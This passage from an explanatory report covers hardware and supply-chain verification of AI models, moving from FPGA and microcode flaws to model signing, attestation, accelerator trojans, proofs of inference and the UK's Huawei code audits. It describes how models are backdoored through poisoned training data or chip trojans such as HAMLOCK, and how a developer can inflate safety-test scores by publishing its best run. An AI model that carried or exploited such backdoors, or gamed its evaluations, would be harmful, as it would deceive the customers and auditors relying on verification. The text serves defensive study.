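The researchers also note that the flaw was visible in Xilinx's public documentation, which describes both the encryption and the register that survives a reset. Checking the chip against its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the flaw was in the specification itself. To find it, someone would have had to ask whether decrypted data could ever reach a readable register.

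### Thrangrycat

In 2019 Red Balloon Security, which researches embedded devices, disclosed CVE-2019-1649, a flaw in Cisco's routers, switches and firewalls. The company named it with three angry-cat emojis, pronounced "Thrangrycat".

The flaw concerns secure boot, in which each program that runs at startup checks the next one before handing over control. Nothing checks the first link in this chain, called the root of trust, so the designers have to trust it. Cisco's Trust Anchor module, introduced in 2013, put this root in an FPGA. Kataria, Housley and colleagues examined the module on the ASR 1001-X router in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (2019). The FPGA loads its bitstream from a flash chip, supplies the main processor with its first program, and checks the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. If the check fails, the FPGA resets the processor after about 100 seconds.

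Cisco had made two mistakes. The FPGA could not authenticate its own bitstream, and the router's operating system included a tool that rewrote the flash chip without authenticating the new file. So an intruder with full control of the operating system could alter the component meant to detect intruders.

The researchers could alter the circuit without understanding it. An FPGA of this family has tens of thousands of logic cells but only 150 to 550 pins, and it can affect the rest of the router only through those pins. For each pin, they generated one bitstream that held the pin high and another that held it low, then compared the two to see which bits differed. They found the pins that reset the processor by trial and error, and disabled the reset by changing 15 bytes. They also had to correct seven 22-bit checksums, which was easy because checksums are meant to catch accidental errors and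 involve no secret.

After the change, the router will run a modified bootloader and the FPGA cannot stop it. The same 15 bytes prevent anyone from updating the flash chip again, so the attacker can prevent a repair. The attack requires full control of the operating system, but Red Balloon disclosed a second flaw, in the router's web interface, that let a logged-in remote attacker run commands with that level of control. An attacker could combine the two flaws to carry out the whole attack over the network.

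In its advisory, Cisco (2019) attributes the problem to an improper check in the code that manages FPGA updates. It stresses that an attacker needs administrator access and a separate exploit for each type of device, and says it knows of no malicious use. There was no workaround. Cisco was still revising the release dates of its fixes in November, six months after the disclosure. Most fixes involved reprogramming a hardware component on site, which could leave the device unusable if it failed.

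Cisco also publicly disputed that the flaw affected Trust Anchor, according to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*. The CERT Coordination Center sided with Red Balloon in *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019), stating that an attacker can bypass the module by manipulating the bitstream. Cisco's updates could block the known route to the flash chip, but they could not make the FPGA check what it loads. Kataria and colleagues think that a proper fix requires new hardware. They treat the software fixes as a first step, since such routers can stay in service for one or two decades.

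### What the two failures teach

Starbleed shows that a device should check data before acting on any of it, because rejecting a bad file at the end does not undo what the device did while reading it.

Thrangrycat shows that an attacker must not be able to rewrite the root of trust, so Red Balloon's researchers recommend making it immutable. But a bug in the immutable part cannot be patched, as happened with Starbleed. The usual compromise is to make as little of the silicon's security logic permanent as possible. In one design that Ender and colleagues discuss, only a signature check is permanent. The chip uses it to verify a small first bitstream containing the decryption circuit, which the manufacturer can replace if somebody breaks it.

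Both halves of this compromise have since turned out to have weaknesses. The design needs a reliable signature check, which Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips were supposed to have. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) disclosed that attackers could make those chips load arbitrary bitstreams without an authentication error if the owner used signatures without making encryption compulsory. Owners can prevent this by burning a fuse that forces encryption, and those who don't care about secrecy don't need to take special care of the encryption key. The other half, decrypting in the replaceable part of the chip, is vulnerable to attackers with physical access and specialized equipment. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* reports that such attackers could read the decrypted data as it crosses a 7-series chip.

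Owners also need a plan for when a key is no longer safe to use. Ender and colleagues observe that using one key for a whole product line simplifies key management but lets an attacker who breaks one unit forge bitstreams for all of them. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024), the company's design software sometimes produced bitstreams with insecure encryption settings. An attacker who had one such bitstream could forge others that any device with the same key would accept. Updating the software prevents new insecure bitstreams, but attackers can still exploit those already distributed, so the owner has to stop using the key. That is feasible if the key is in battery-backed memory and much harder if it is in fuses.

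A signature made with a stolen private key passes verification just as a genuine one does, and an old bitstream with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The device therefore needs some way to check which keys and versions the owner has withdrawn.

### How publishers sign a model

A model is a folder containing a configuration, a tokenizer (the table that turns text into tokens) and the weights, which developers often split across several files. Someone can change what the model does by altering only the tokenizer, so a useful signature has to cover the whole folder.

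*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to sign model files, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and stores the manifest and signature together in a separate file, leaving the model files unchanged. The recipient's software first checks the signature on the manifest with the public key, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

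The specification leaves open where the key comes from. A company can use its existing certificates, a plain key pair, or Sigstore, a free software-signing service that avoids long-lived keys. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a company email address, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in Rekor, a public transparency log. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them undetected. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains Rekor's role.

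This handles part of the key-loss problem. A thief who steals an expired key cannot do much with it. A thief who steals the login can still sign as the company, but the fake signature appears in the log, where the company can find it if it checks. Publishers who use their own certificates don't need the log and don't automatically get this protection.

The rule of checking before use also applies to models, because some older model formats can run code while a program loads them. A recipient who opens the model first and verifies it afterward repeats the mistake behind Starbleed. Hashing one 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 from NVIDIA's catalog at one gigabyte a second would take a little over two minutes, which is negligible for a download but more annoying for a server that reloads the model many times a day.

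### Who signs and who verifies

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025, and the specification followed in June. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, and claims that NGC was the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental. Google's Kaggle, a hub for datasets and models, has tried a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them, according to OpenSSF. By March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, had published guidance for producers and consumers of signed models, including maturity levels that organizations can work through.

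These are mostly large companies that also helped to write the tools. Less can be said about verification, which the publishers leave to the person who downloads the model. NVIDIA tells users to install a tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check. Many people will skip the check. The certificate also comes from the same NGC service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could presumably replace the model, signature and certificate together, and only users who had kept an older copy of the certificate would notice. Because the certificate is the root of trust, it should reach users by a separate route.

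NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on such a copy confirms that NVIDIA published those files and that nobody has changed them since. A user would also need Meta's signature as evidence that they are the files Meta released.

Many people also run a file that the original developer never signed. To fit a model onto a laptop, they download a quantized version, whose weights somebody has rounded to fewer bits. Rounding changes nearly every number, so the developer's hashes no longer match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines how far users could verify such files, using the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models, in August 2026. Of these, 198 repositories from 61 publishers contained a usable file. To connect one of these files to the original, a user would need the full-precision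 weights, the rounding recipe and the version of the conversion software, because some settings depend on the version. The publisher of the quantized copy can sign it, but then the user has to trust the publisher instead of the developer.

### A poisoned model with a valid signature

Suppose a company trains a model to sort insurance claims, and someone slips examples into the training data that teach it to approve any claim containing a certain phrase. Without noticing, the company hashes the files, signs the manifest and publishes the model. An unrelated attacker also puts an altered copy on a public hub. The table shows what a customer who verifies the download would find.

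| Download | File hashes | Signature on manifest | Verdict | Training backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own release | All match | Valid | Accept | Yes |
| Hub copy with one weight altered | Weights file differs | Valid | Reject | Yes |
| Same copy, manifest rewritten to match | All match | Invalid | Reject | Yes |
| Same copy, attacker signs the new manifest | All match | Valid, but the attacker's | Reject if the customer checks who signed | Yes |
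| Copy that another firm retrained to remove the backdoor | Weights file differs | Valid | Reject | No |

The check works as intended in every row, yet it accepts the poisoned release and rejects the repaired one. The company signed the release after training, so the hashes match the poisoned weights. The firm that repaired the model would have to sign its own version, and the customer would have to decide whether to trust that firm.

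The fourth row depends on the customer knowing whose signature to expect. Sigstore's verification command requires the user to name the expected signer, which prevents them from accepting a valid signature from anyone else. An attacker can also delete the signature file. As long as most models are unsigned, a customer who also uses unsigned models has little reason to find a missing signature suspicious.

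An FPGA accepts a trojan that was in the design before the company authenticated the bitstream. A valid signature at download also does not prove that a server is still running the downloaded files a month later. Proving that requires evidence from the server itself.

The signature becomes more useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. Customers can compare hashes to find out whether they have the bad release, and the company cannot plausibly blame a hub. But the signature remains valid, so the backdoored model will still pass verification for new users unless the company publishes a list of withdrawn versions and customers check it.

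## Proving which firmware a machine is running

A customer who rents a server can't open the case and read its flash chips. The server's own report of which firmware it loaded doesn't help much, because an intruder who replaced the firmware could also falsify the report. Engineers therefore make each program record the next one before starting it, and keep the record in a chip that later programs cannot rewrite. The chip signs the record, and a distant computer checks this signed record, called an attestation.

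### Measured boot

On an ordinary PC the chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It contains a few registers that software can read freely but can change in only one way. The software gives the TPM a measurement, which is the hash of some program or setting, and the TPM computes

new = H(old || measurement)

Here "old" is the register's current value, || means writing one value after the other, and H is a hash function. Engineers call this extending the register. *Platform Configuration Registers* (Arthur and Challener) notes that the calculation is one-way, so nobody can remove a measurement.

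According to lecture slides from Stanford, the first block of the BIOS, the PC's startup firmware, sets the registers to 0, measures the rest of the BIOS, and then runs it. The BIOS measures the program at the start of the disk before running it, and that program does the same for the operating system's loader. Because the loader is measured before it runs, a tampered loader cannot keep its own hash out of the register.

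Real hash values are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy hash to show how the chain behaves. The hash is the remainder after dividing the data, read as one long number, by 997. The machine has three components of three bytes each, with every byte written as three digits, and a register that starts at 000.

| Component | Bytes | Measurement | Register afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
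| Startup firmware | 072 101 108 | 062 | 062 |
| Bootloader | 184 001 076 | 738 | 924 |
| Kernel | 233 045 019 | 257 | 038 |

The bootloader's bytes form the number 184,001,076, which leaves a remainder of 738 when divided by 997. Appending 738 to the old register value, 062, gives 062738, which leaves 924 as the new register value. The kernel's remainder is 257, and appending it to 924 gives 924257, which leaves 038.

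If somebody changes the bootloader's middle byte from 001 to 002, the bootloader's measurement becomes 741 and the register goes to 927. The unchanged kernel still measures 257, but the register's final value is 047 instead of 038.

The machine sends the signed final value with a log of the individual measurements. The checker repeats the calculation from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and looks up each entry in a list of known-good measurements. One register can therefore cover any number of components.

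A malicious bootloader could still misreport what loads after it. With the toy hash, it can report 248 for the kernel instead of 257, so that the register ends at 038 and the attacker can send the original log undetected. Nobody knows how to find such a value for a hash like SHA-256, and the security of measured boot depends on that.

An intruder could replay a signed value from before the break-in. To prevent this, in the procedure on slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the remote server picks a fresh 20-byte challenge, which the TPM signs along with the registers. The signing key never leaves the TPM, and a certificate from the TPM's vendor lets the server trace the key to a real chip.

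Measured boot lets any program start, so a machine with an altered bootloader will still run it but end up with a different number in its registers. Secure boot, which Cisco's routers used, instead refuses to start a program that fails its check. The advantage of measured boot is that another computer, out of the intruder's reach, decides whether to trust the machine. However, the registers describe what the machine loaded at startup. If someone later breaks into the running operating system through an ordinary bug, the registers will usually still hold the good values.

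The first block of the BIOS is the root of trust, so nothing measures it. The TPM can't compensate for this, because it only records what other software gives it. A tampered first block could send it the hash of the genuine BIOS, and the TPM would sign the result. Intel explains that a virtual machine's TPM is typically software in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, so a customer who rents one has to trust the hypervisor too.

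### Who checks the evidence

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines terms for the parties involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, published it as RFC 9334. One of its examples is a healthcare system that sends patient records to a machine only after confirming that the machine is in a good state. Suppose a hospital wants to do this with a rented server that runs its language model.

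| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The rented server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device measures and signs properly | The processor's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good values | The firmware vendors and the model's publisher |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against those values | An attestation service |
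| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The hospital's records system |

Two more roles belong to the people who write the rules, one for the verifier's policy and one for the relying party's.

The hospital can get the verifier's verdict on the server in two ways. The server can obtain the verdict and show it to the hospital, as a traveler shows a passport, or the hospital can forward the server's evidence to the verifier, as an employer does with a background check. In the first case, the server may keep the verdict for reuse, which is convenient, but the verdict then reflects the server's state when the verifier last checked it.

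One organization can take several of these roles. A cloud company might run the server, operate the verifier and supply the reference values, and the hospital would then still be relying on the company's word, despite the cryptography. Attestation is more useful to the hospital if somebody else supplies the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues describe systems as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and they distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the machine, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it.

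### Protect, detect, recover

Attestation only reveals a problem. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-193, also covers preventing and fixing one. It sets out three duties for device makers, which Regenscheid's 2017 draft defines. Protection means keeping firmware and its critical data intact, for example by checking that updates are authentic. Detection means noticing when either has become corrupted, and recovery means restoring their integrity.

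According to the draft, a computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, such as those in disk controllers, network controllers and graphics chips. A measured boot that covers the BIOS, the bootloader and the kernel can leave most of them out. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), which announced the final version, adds that people may rarely or never update a device's firmware.

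The Cisco routers in the Thrangrycat case were especially hard to recover because the change that disabled the check also blocked repairs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a remedy for malware that prevents a device from restarting. A timer in a protected part of the device forces a reset into a known good state if it stops receiving regular, fresh verdicts about the device's health. The attacker would have to compromise the timer as well.

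Recovering a model would be easy in one sense, because the operator can reload the published files. But "a state of integrity" then means only that the model matches what the developer published.

### EntrySign

Every measurement assumes that the processor calculating the hash does what its manual describes. A processor carries out many of its instructions using an internal program called microcode, which the manufacturer can patch. AMD's processors are supposed to accept only patches signed by AMD. In 2024 a team at Google found a vulnerability, later known as EntrySign, that let them get around that check.

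The signature covers a short value computed from the patch. AMD computed this value with a function called CMAC instead of an ordinary hash. CMAC processes the data in blocks:

Xᵢ = E(Xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

Mᵢ is a block of the patch, E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ is XOR, and the last X (after a small adjustment to the last block) is the result. Suppose an attacker replaces M₁ with something else, so that X₁ becomes X₁′. The attacker then changes the next block to

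M₂′ = M₂ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ X₁′

The processor computes X₁′ ⊕ M₂′, which equals X₁ ⊕ M₂, so X₂ and every later value are unchanged. The attacker can't freely choose the contents of one block, but gets a different patch with the same result. The toy hash has the same weakness. After changing the bootloader to 184 002 076, an attacker who knows how the hash works can change the last byte to 073, which makes the measurement 738 again.

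This attack requires the secret key, because the attacker has to compute X₁ and X₁′. CMAC is a sound way to authenticate messages between two parties who both keep the key secret. But, as with HMAC in FPGAs, every device that checks files has to hold the key, so extracting it from one AMD processor exposes all the others that share it. In this case, finding the key did not require a microscope. According to Google's account, excerpted on a public mailing list by the security researcher Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in NIST's publication about CMAC, and AMD reused it until at least Zen 4.

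The processor also used CMAC to recognize AMD's public key. The Google team broke both uses by making public keys with the same CMAC value as AMD's, and a patch that could share the signature of something AMD had legitimately signed. As a demonstration, they released a patch that makes the processor's random number instruction always return 4. It marks the number as invalid so that properly written software will reject it.

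An attacker must already have administrator rights on the physical machine, outside any virtual machine. The problem therefore seems minor on a desktop computer, where an administrator can do almost anything anyway, but it is serious for confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's virtual machine to protect it from the cloud company's own administrators. Google warns in its advisory that forged microcode could break this protection in AMD's newest version, SEV-SNP, and could also compromise a technique for starting a fresh chain of measurements on a machine that is already running.

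Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. In January a motherboard maker listed the fix on a download page, and somebody deleted the mention within a day or so. When people on the mailing list asked whether an attacker could undo the fix by loading older microcode, Tavis Ormandy, one of the finders, said he wasn't sure yet. Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February 2025 and published the technical details on 5 March. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash. It also updates a separate security processor so that the new check is active before the main cores can load a tampered patch.

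AMD lists the corrected versions for each processor line and added its Zen 5 chips to the affected products only on 7 April. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* groups the flaw with a related one under the name EntrySign and lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161*, the company has little or no visibility into the vendors' binary files and in most cases merely delivers them to users.

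Attestation is part of the remedy, because a customer's virtual machine can read the processor's security version in its attestation report and refuse to work on a server without the fix. Old reports are harder to interpret. A report from November 2024 in which every value is as expected could have come from a clean server or from one whose administrator had loaded forged microcode.

### Hashing weights into a protected environment

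The same chain can extend from the firmware and operating system to the model. A program in a protected environment, such as an encrypted virtual machine, loads the weights, hashes them and adds the hash to the evidence. The hospital sends a fresh challenge, gets back a signed report, and compares the hash with the one in the publisher's signed manifest.

The program must hash the copy it will use. If it hashes the file on disk and then rereads the file to load it, an administrator can swap the file in between. Like a signed manifest, the evidence should cover the tokenizer as well as the weights. It should also cover any adapters, the server's fixed instructions to the model, and the program that runs the model.

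Large models run on GPUs, so the weights leave the main processor's protected memory. To protect them there, NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU produces its own evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe how to handle a machine made of several such parts, such as a large router with many slots. A lead component collects evidence from the others and forwards it with a description of how they fit together. A server with eight GPUs could work the same way, and the verifier would have to reject the server if one GPU's evidence were missing.

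Their document mentions a different use, in which a manufacturer wants to run its machine learning model on devices it has sold without letting the customers see the weights. The device attests to the manufacturer, which then releases the model or its decryption key. Here the model's owner is the relying party and the customer is a possible attacker. A company could combine the two uses with the same machinery, so that a customer receives a hash proving that the weights haven't changed but never gets the weights themselves. That customer could not run any of the comparisons or searches that need the file.

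The protected environment also has to withstand attacks by people with physical access to the server. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that such attacks could defeat the protections of current trusted execution environments. Birkholz and colleagues had already allowed for the possibility of such attacks, and suggest that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises while rejecting an identical one elsewhere. A hospital that rents its server has to trust the data center's physical security and staff instead.

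### Binding a test score to the weights

Developers publish scores from safety tests, and the reader usually has no means of confirming that the tested model is the one on sale. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside a protected environment, and includes a prototype that works with Llama 3.1. The environment loads the weights, the test program and the questions, runs the test, and signs something like

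H(weights) || H(test program) || H(questions) || score || challenge

A customer can then compare the first hash with that of the model they're using. This also works for a developer and an auditor who distrust each other, because the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the questions. They must still agree on the test program and confirm that the binary in the environment matches the source code they read.

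A score for the full-precision model is bound to those exact weights, so it can't prove anything about a quantized or fine-tuned copy. The customer has to repeat the test or argue that the change was harmless.

A developer can also cheat without falsifying anything, by running a test many times and publishing only the best result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so scores vary from run to run. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions acceptably. Its score will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 20 runs will typically be around 87. All 20 attestations will be genuine. To prevent this, the auditor could supply the random numbers as part of the challenge, or require every run to appear in a public log.

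And of course an attested score won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the questions.

### Trojans in the accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that specializes in the arithmetic of neural networks. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. The trojan recognizes the target model as its weights pass through the chip and replaces a few of them before the calculation. The weights in the computer's memory stay as the developer published them. In a test with a model that reads traffic signs, replacing 30 weights made the model misread stop signs with a trigger pattern as right-of-way signs, while it still read other signs correctly. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and no slower.

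In this situation, the hashes of the weights and the firmware are both correct. The accelerator could even attest to its own identity, because it is the chip that the manufacturer made.

The attack is demanding because it requires tampering with the chip's design or manufacture and later reaching the installed device to load the replacement weights. Warnecke and colleagues believe that nation-states and multinational corporations could manage it. The 30 replaced weights were 0.069% of the model, so it had only about 43,000 in total. Thirty might not be enough in a language model with billions of weights, though the attacker might also need far less than 0.069%.

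The researchers assume that the designer or a supplier of circuit blocks put the trojan into the design itself, so comparing the finished chip with its design file would not reveal it. They see reverse engineering the circuit as difficult but the only viable option.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they react strongly to the trigger, and a small circuit detects that reaction and forces the wrong answer. On ordinary hardware, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of the trigger images. On the malicious chip, the simplest version of the attack succeeded every time on all four image collections. Two programs that scan models for backdoors found nothing,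 which makes sense because the model alone doesn't misbehave.

HAMLOCK alters the model's weights, so a customer who checked them against the original hash would notice. But the attack targets customers who hand their model to a manufacturer and get back a working device, and they may never make that check.

Amgain and colleagues' claim that the added circuit is undetectable seems too strong. They base it on the circuit's area and power consumption, which they say fall within normal manufacturing variation. That argument applies to power measurements, and even there Help Net Security reports an increase of a few percent for one version on one of the three chips. If a foundry added the circuit, the microscope method would look for the extra cells directly, whatever their power consumption. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, recommends checking the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal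 behavior while it operates. He expects the triggering mechanism to also work on accelerators that run language models, but the published tests used only image classifiers.

### Checking the arithmetic

If the chip is under suspicion, a customer can ask for evidence about the answer instead. Checking some calculations is much cheaper than doing them. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, and for this there is a simple test named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. A server claims that A × B = C. The customer picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

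A(Br) = Cr

Take a small case:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

With r = (3, 5), Br is (45, 61), and A(Br) is (167, 379). Cr is also (167, 379), so the claim passes. If a faulty chip had given 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (167, 384) and the customer would notice. The server must not know r in advance, or it could prepare a wrong answer that passes. In this way r serves much the same purpose as the challenge in attestation.

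For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for repeating the ordinary matrix multiplication. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and r is random, the chance that a wrong answer passes the check is at most 1 in p, and p can easily be larger than 10¹⁸.

This check requires the customer to have the weights and all the intermediate results, which is impractical for a large model. Cryptographic proofs of computation remove this requirement. The server claims that its final output is correct, and a series of random questions reduces that claim to one about the previous layer, and so on, until only a claim about the input and the weights remains.

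*Verifiable ASICs* (2016) applied such proofs to the problem of untrusted factories. A customer orders a fast chip from an advanced foundry they don't trust and a slower chip from an older foundry they do. The fast chip produces both the answer and the proof, and the slow chip checks the proof. The arrangement is only worthwhile if the two chips together outperform the trusted chip doing all the work. The paper showed that they could match or beat the trusted chip for some kinds of computation, but not for computation in general.

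*SafetyNets* (2017) extended the approach to neural networks running on somebody else's server, and reported low overhead for both sides. However, the networks had only three or four layers, and the method could handle only networks built from additions and multiplications. The usual activation functions need comparisons, such as whether a number is above zero, which are awkward to express that way, so *SafetyNets* used squaring instead. More recent systems handle the usual functions by proving that each input and output appear together in a lookup table. They can also keep the weights secret, so that the customer sees only a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights as a hash does.

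Checking a proof is fast, but for a language model with billions of weights, the prover takes far longer to generate the proof than to generate the answer. That delay may be acceptable for an occasional audit or a high-stakes decision, but probably not for a chatbot. Proof systems also calculate with whole numbers in a limited range, so the developer has to round the weights first, and the proof applies to the rounded model.

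The two methods have different weaknesses. The table applies when the customer holds the right reference value or commitment and checks the proof on a machine they trust.

| Problem | Attested hash of the weights | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered a weights file on the server | Caught | Caught |
| The server's administrator loaded forged microcode | Not reliable | Caught if the answer is wrong |
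| The accelerator replaces weights during the calculation | Missed | Caught |
| The model and chip share a backdoor, as in HAMLOCK | Caught if the reference predates the change | Caught |
| The training data contained a backdoor | Missed | Missed |

A proof doesn't depend on the hardware that produced it, so forged microcode and a malicious accelerator don't defeat it. Like signatures, both methods fail to detect a backdoor that came from the training data. They also don't show whether the weights came from the data the developer describes.

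Where proofs are impractical, operators could repeat a random sample of requests on a chip from another manufacturer and compare the answers. The comparison needs some tolerance, since uncompromised chips can round slightly differently. Checking 1% of requests works fairly well against frequent faults. If 100 requests go wrong, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. A trojan that acts only once, when the attacker triggers it, would go undetected 99% of the time.

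## Matching a binary to its source

A signature shows who published a file, and attestation shows which file a machine is running. Neither shows that the file came from the publisher's source code, even if a customer has read that code. The direct way to check is to rebuild the program from the source and compare the result with the file in use. Engineers call a match binary equivalence, and the UK government spent about ten years trying to get one for network equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

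### Huawei's code in Banbury

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It resulted from an agreement between Huawei and the British government about the company's role in national phone and broadband networks. Huawei owns and funds the centre, but the staff need the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The government's technical experts, first at the intelligence agency GCHQ and later at its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approve the list of products to examine. The Oversight Board began work in 2014 and reports every year to the national security adviser. The head of the NCSC chairs it, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

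Staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury could read Huawei's source code, which most buyers of network equipment cannot do. To show that this code matched the product Huawei shipped to customers, they had to obtain Huawei's compilers and settings, build the product themselves, and compare it with the shipped version. The two did not have to be identical, but someone had to be able to explain every difference.

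HCSEC's inspectors first tried to match a binary to its source in 2011 and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought, so the inspectors had only part of the program's source.

The board's early assessments were nevertheless favorable. Engadget's *UK report concludes Huawei's no threat to national security* (2015) quotes the board's conclusion that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The table covers the matching work starting with the next report.

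| Report | Progress on matching | Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Early work "shows promise" | Technical work appropriate for the current stage |
| 2017 | Source incomplete, builds not repeatable | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | One product matched, not yet in use | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | Same product, which no operator could use | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight product builds matched | Only limited assurance |
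| 2021 | Eight product builds met the test | No overall improvement in software quality |

The Oversight Board's 2016 report calls binary equivalence one of the key capabilities for long-term assurance. The government's page for the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeats that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. But according to the board's later summary, the 2017 report also disclosed the missing source code and Huawei's failure to build a product the same way twice. A year later, the board drew a more cautious conclusion from the same two problems.

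Huawei had sent the source code again by December 2017, and each new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The 2018 report describes a pilot with four products from different parts of the company, none of which could be built repeatably at first. After what the board called significant effort from all sides, one could, and the board hoped that Huawei would do the same for the rest of its range by mid-2020.

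The next year, no British operator could install the one matched product, a piece of broadband equipment, because it depended on software versions that their networks lacked. HCSEC had not finished checking any of the other three. In the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the NCSC blames Huawei's build process. The virtual machines that built the software already contained stray source code and leftovers from earlier builds. Many tools were long out of support, and some could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of these environments, and it agreed with the NCSC that Huawei should redesign the process from scratch.

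The board also said that linking source to binary gives no assurance about the quality or security of either, a point that applies well beyond Huawei. For example, Huawei's coding rules required programmers to copy data in memory with a safe function that checks whether the data fits. In the software for one 4G base station, HCSEC found lines that redefined a function with "SAFE" in its name as the ordinary, unchecked one. Reviewers who saw the safe name throughout the program could easily have assumed that the copying was checked, and a perfect match with the binary would not have corrected them. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

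The board gave fairly narrow assurances. It said that people in the UK understood the defects in the installed equipment reasonably well, and that the NCSC could direct Huawei to repair them in an emergency. It would not promise that anyone could manage the risks in the long term, or that the same knowledge would apply to new products. The NCSC also said it did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

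Huawei (2019) overstated the evidence when it responded that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. The NCSC had attributed the flaws it knew about to poor engineering, but had said in the same document that nobody could be confident the inspected source was what ran in British networks. The inspection was therefore weak evidence that the software in those networks had no backdoors.

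HCSEC verified eight product builds in 2019, which gave the board confidence that the centre had inspected those specific products. But each match was still a one-off project for the UK, and the NCSC wanted Huawei's normal development process to produce matching builds routinely. The operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and HCSEC had to analyze every one. HCSEC reported significantly more vulnerabilities that year, which the NCSC attributed partly to the centre getting better at finding them.

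The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* again gives eight builds for 2020, without stating whether they were the same eight. Huawei had by then promised matching builds for every product it sold to British carriers from December 2020. But when the United States tightened its export rules in May 2020, Huawei had already begun replacing American components in its products. The NCSC doubted that it and HCSEC could still provide enough assurance for some of the new equipment, and in July it advised operators to stop buying certain products. The government announced at the same time that Huawei equipment would be removed from the 5G networks by 2027.

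### Builds that anyone can repeat

Much of Huawei's trouble was an extreme case of a common problem, which is that two builds of the same source can have different hashes even when nobody has tampered with either. A compiler may write the current time or the name of the source folder into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Comparing the hashes doesn't show whether the difference is a date or a trojan.

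A build is reproducible if anyone who has the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same bits. Developers achieve this mostly through tedious work, such as recording the exact version of every tool, replacing the current time with a fixed date and sorting the files before compiling them. Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, has been doing this work on its packages for more than a decade.

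If the rebuilt binary doesn't match exactly, an expert has to explain every difference, as HCSEC had to. An attack can be as small as a harmless difference such as a timestamp. Red Balloon's researchers disabled the check in Cisco's routers by changing fifteen bytes. With a reproducible build, the checker only has to compare two hashes and needs no expertise in the program.

Reproducible builds also let strangers check each other's builds. If an attacker breaks into a publisher's build server and adds a trojan to the binary, a volunteer who builds the same source on a laptop will get a different hash. To go undetected, the attacker would have to compromise the volunteers as well. HCSEC was a single checker that depended on the manufacturer for the source, tools and instructions.

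### A trojan in the compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in a 1984 lecture how an attacker could defeat all of this with a trojan that appears in no source code. The attacker first changes the compiler's source in two places.

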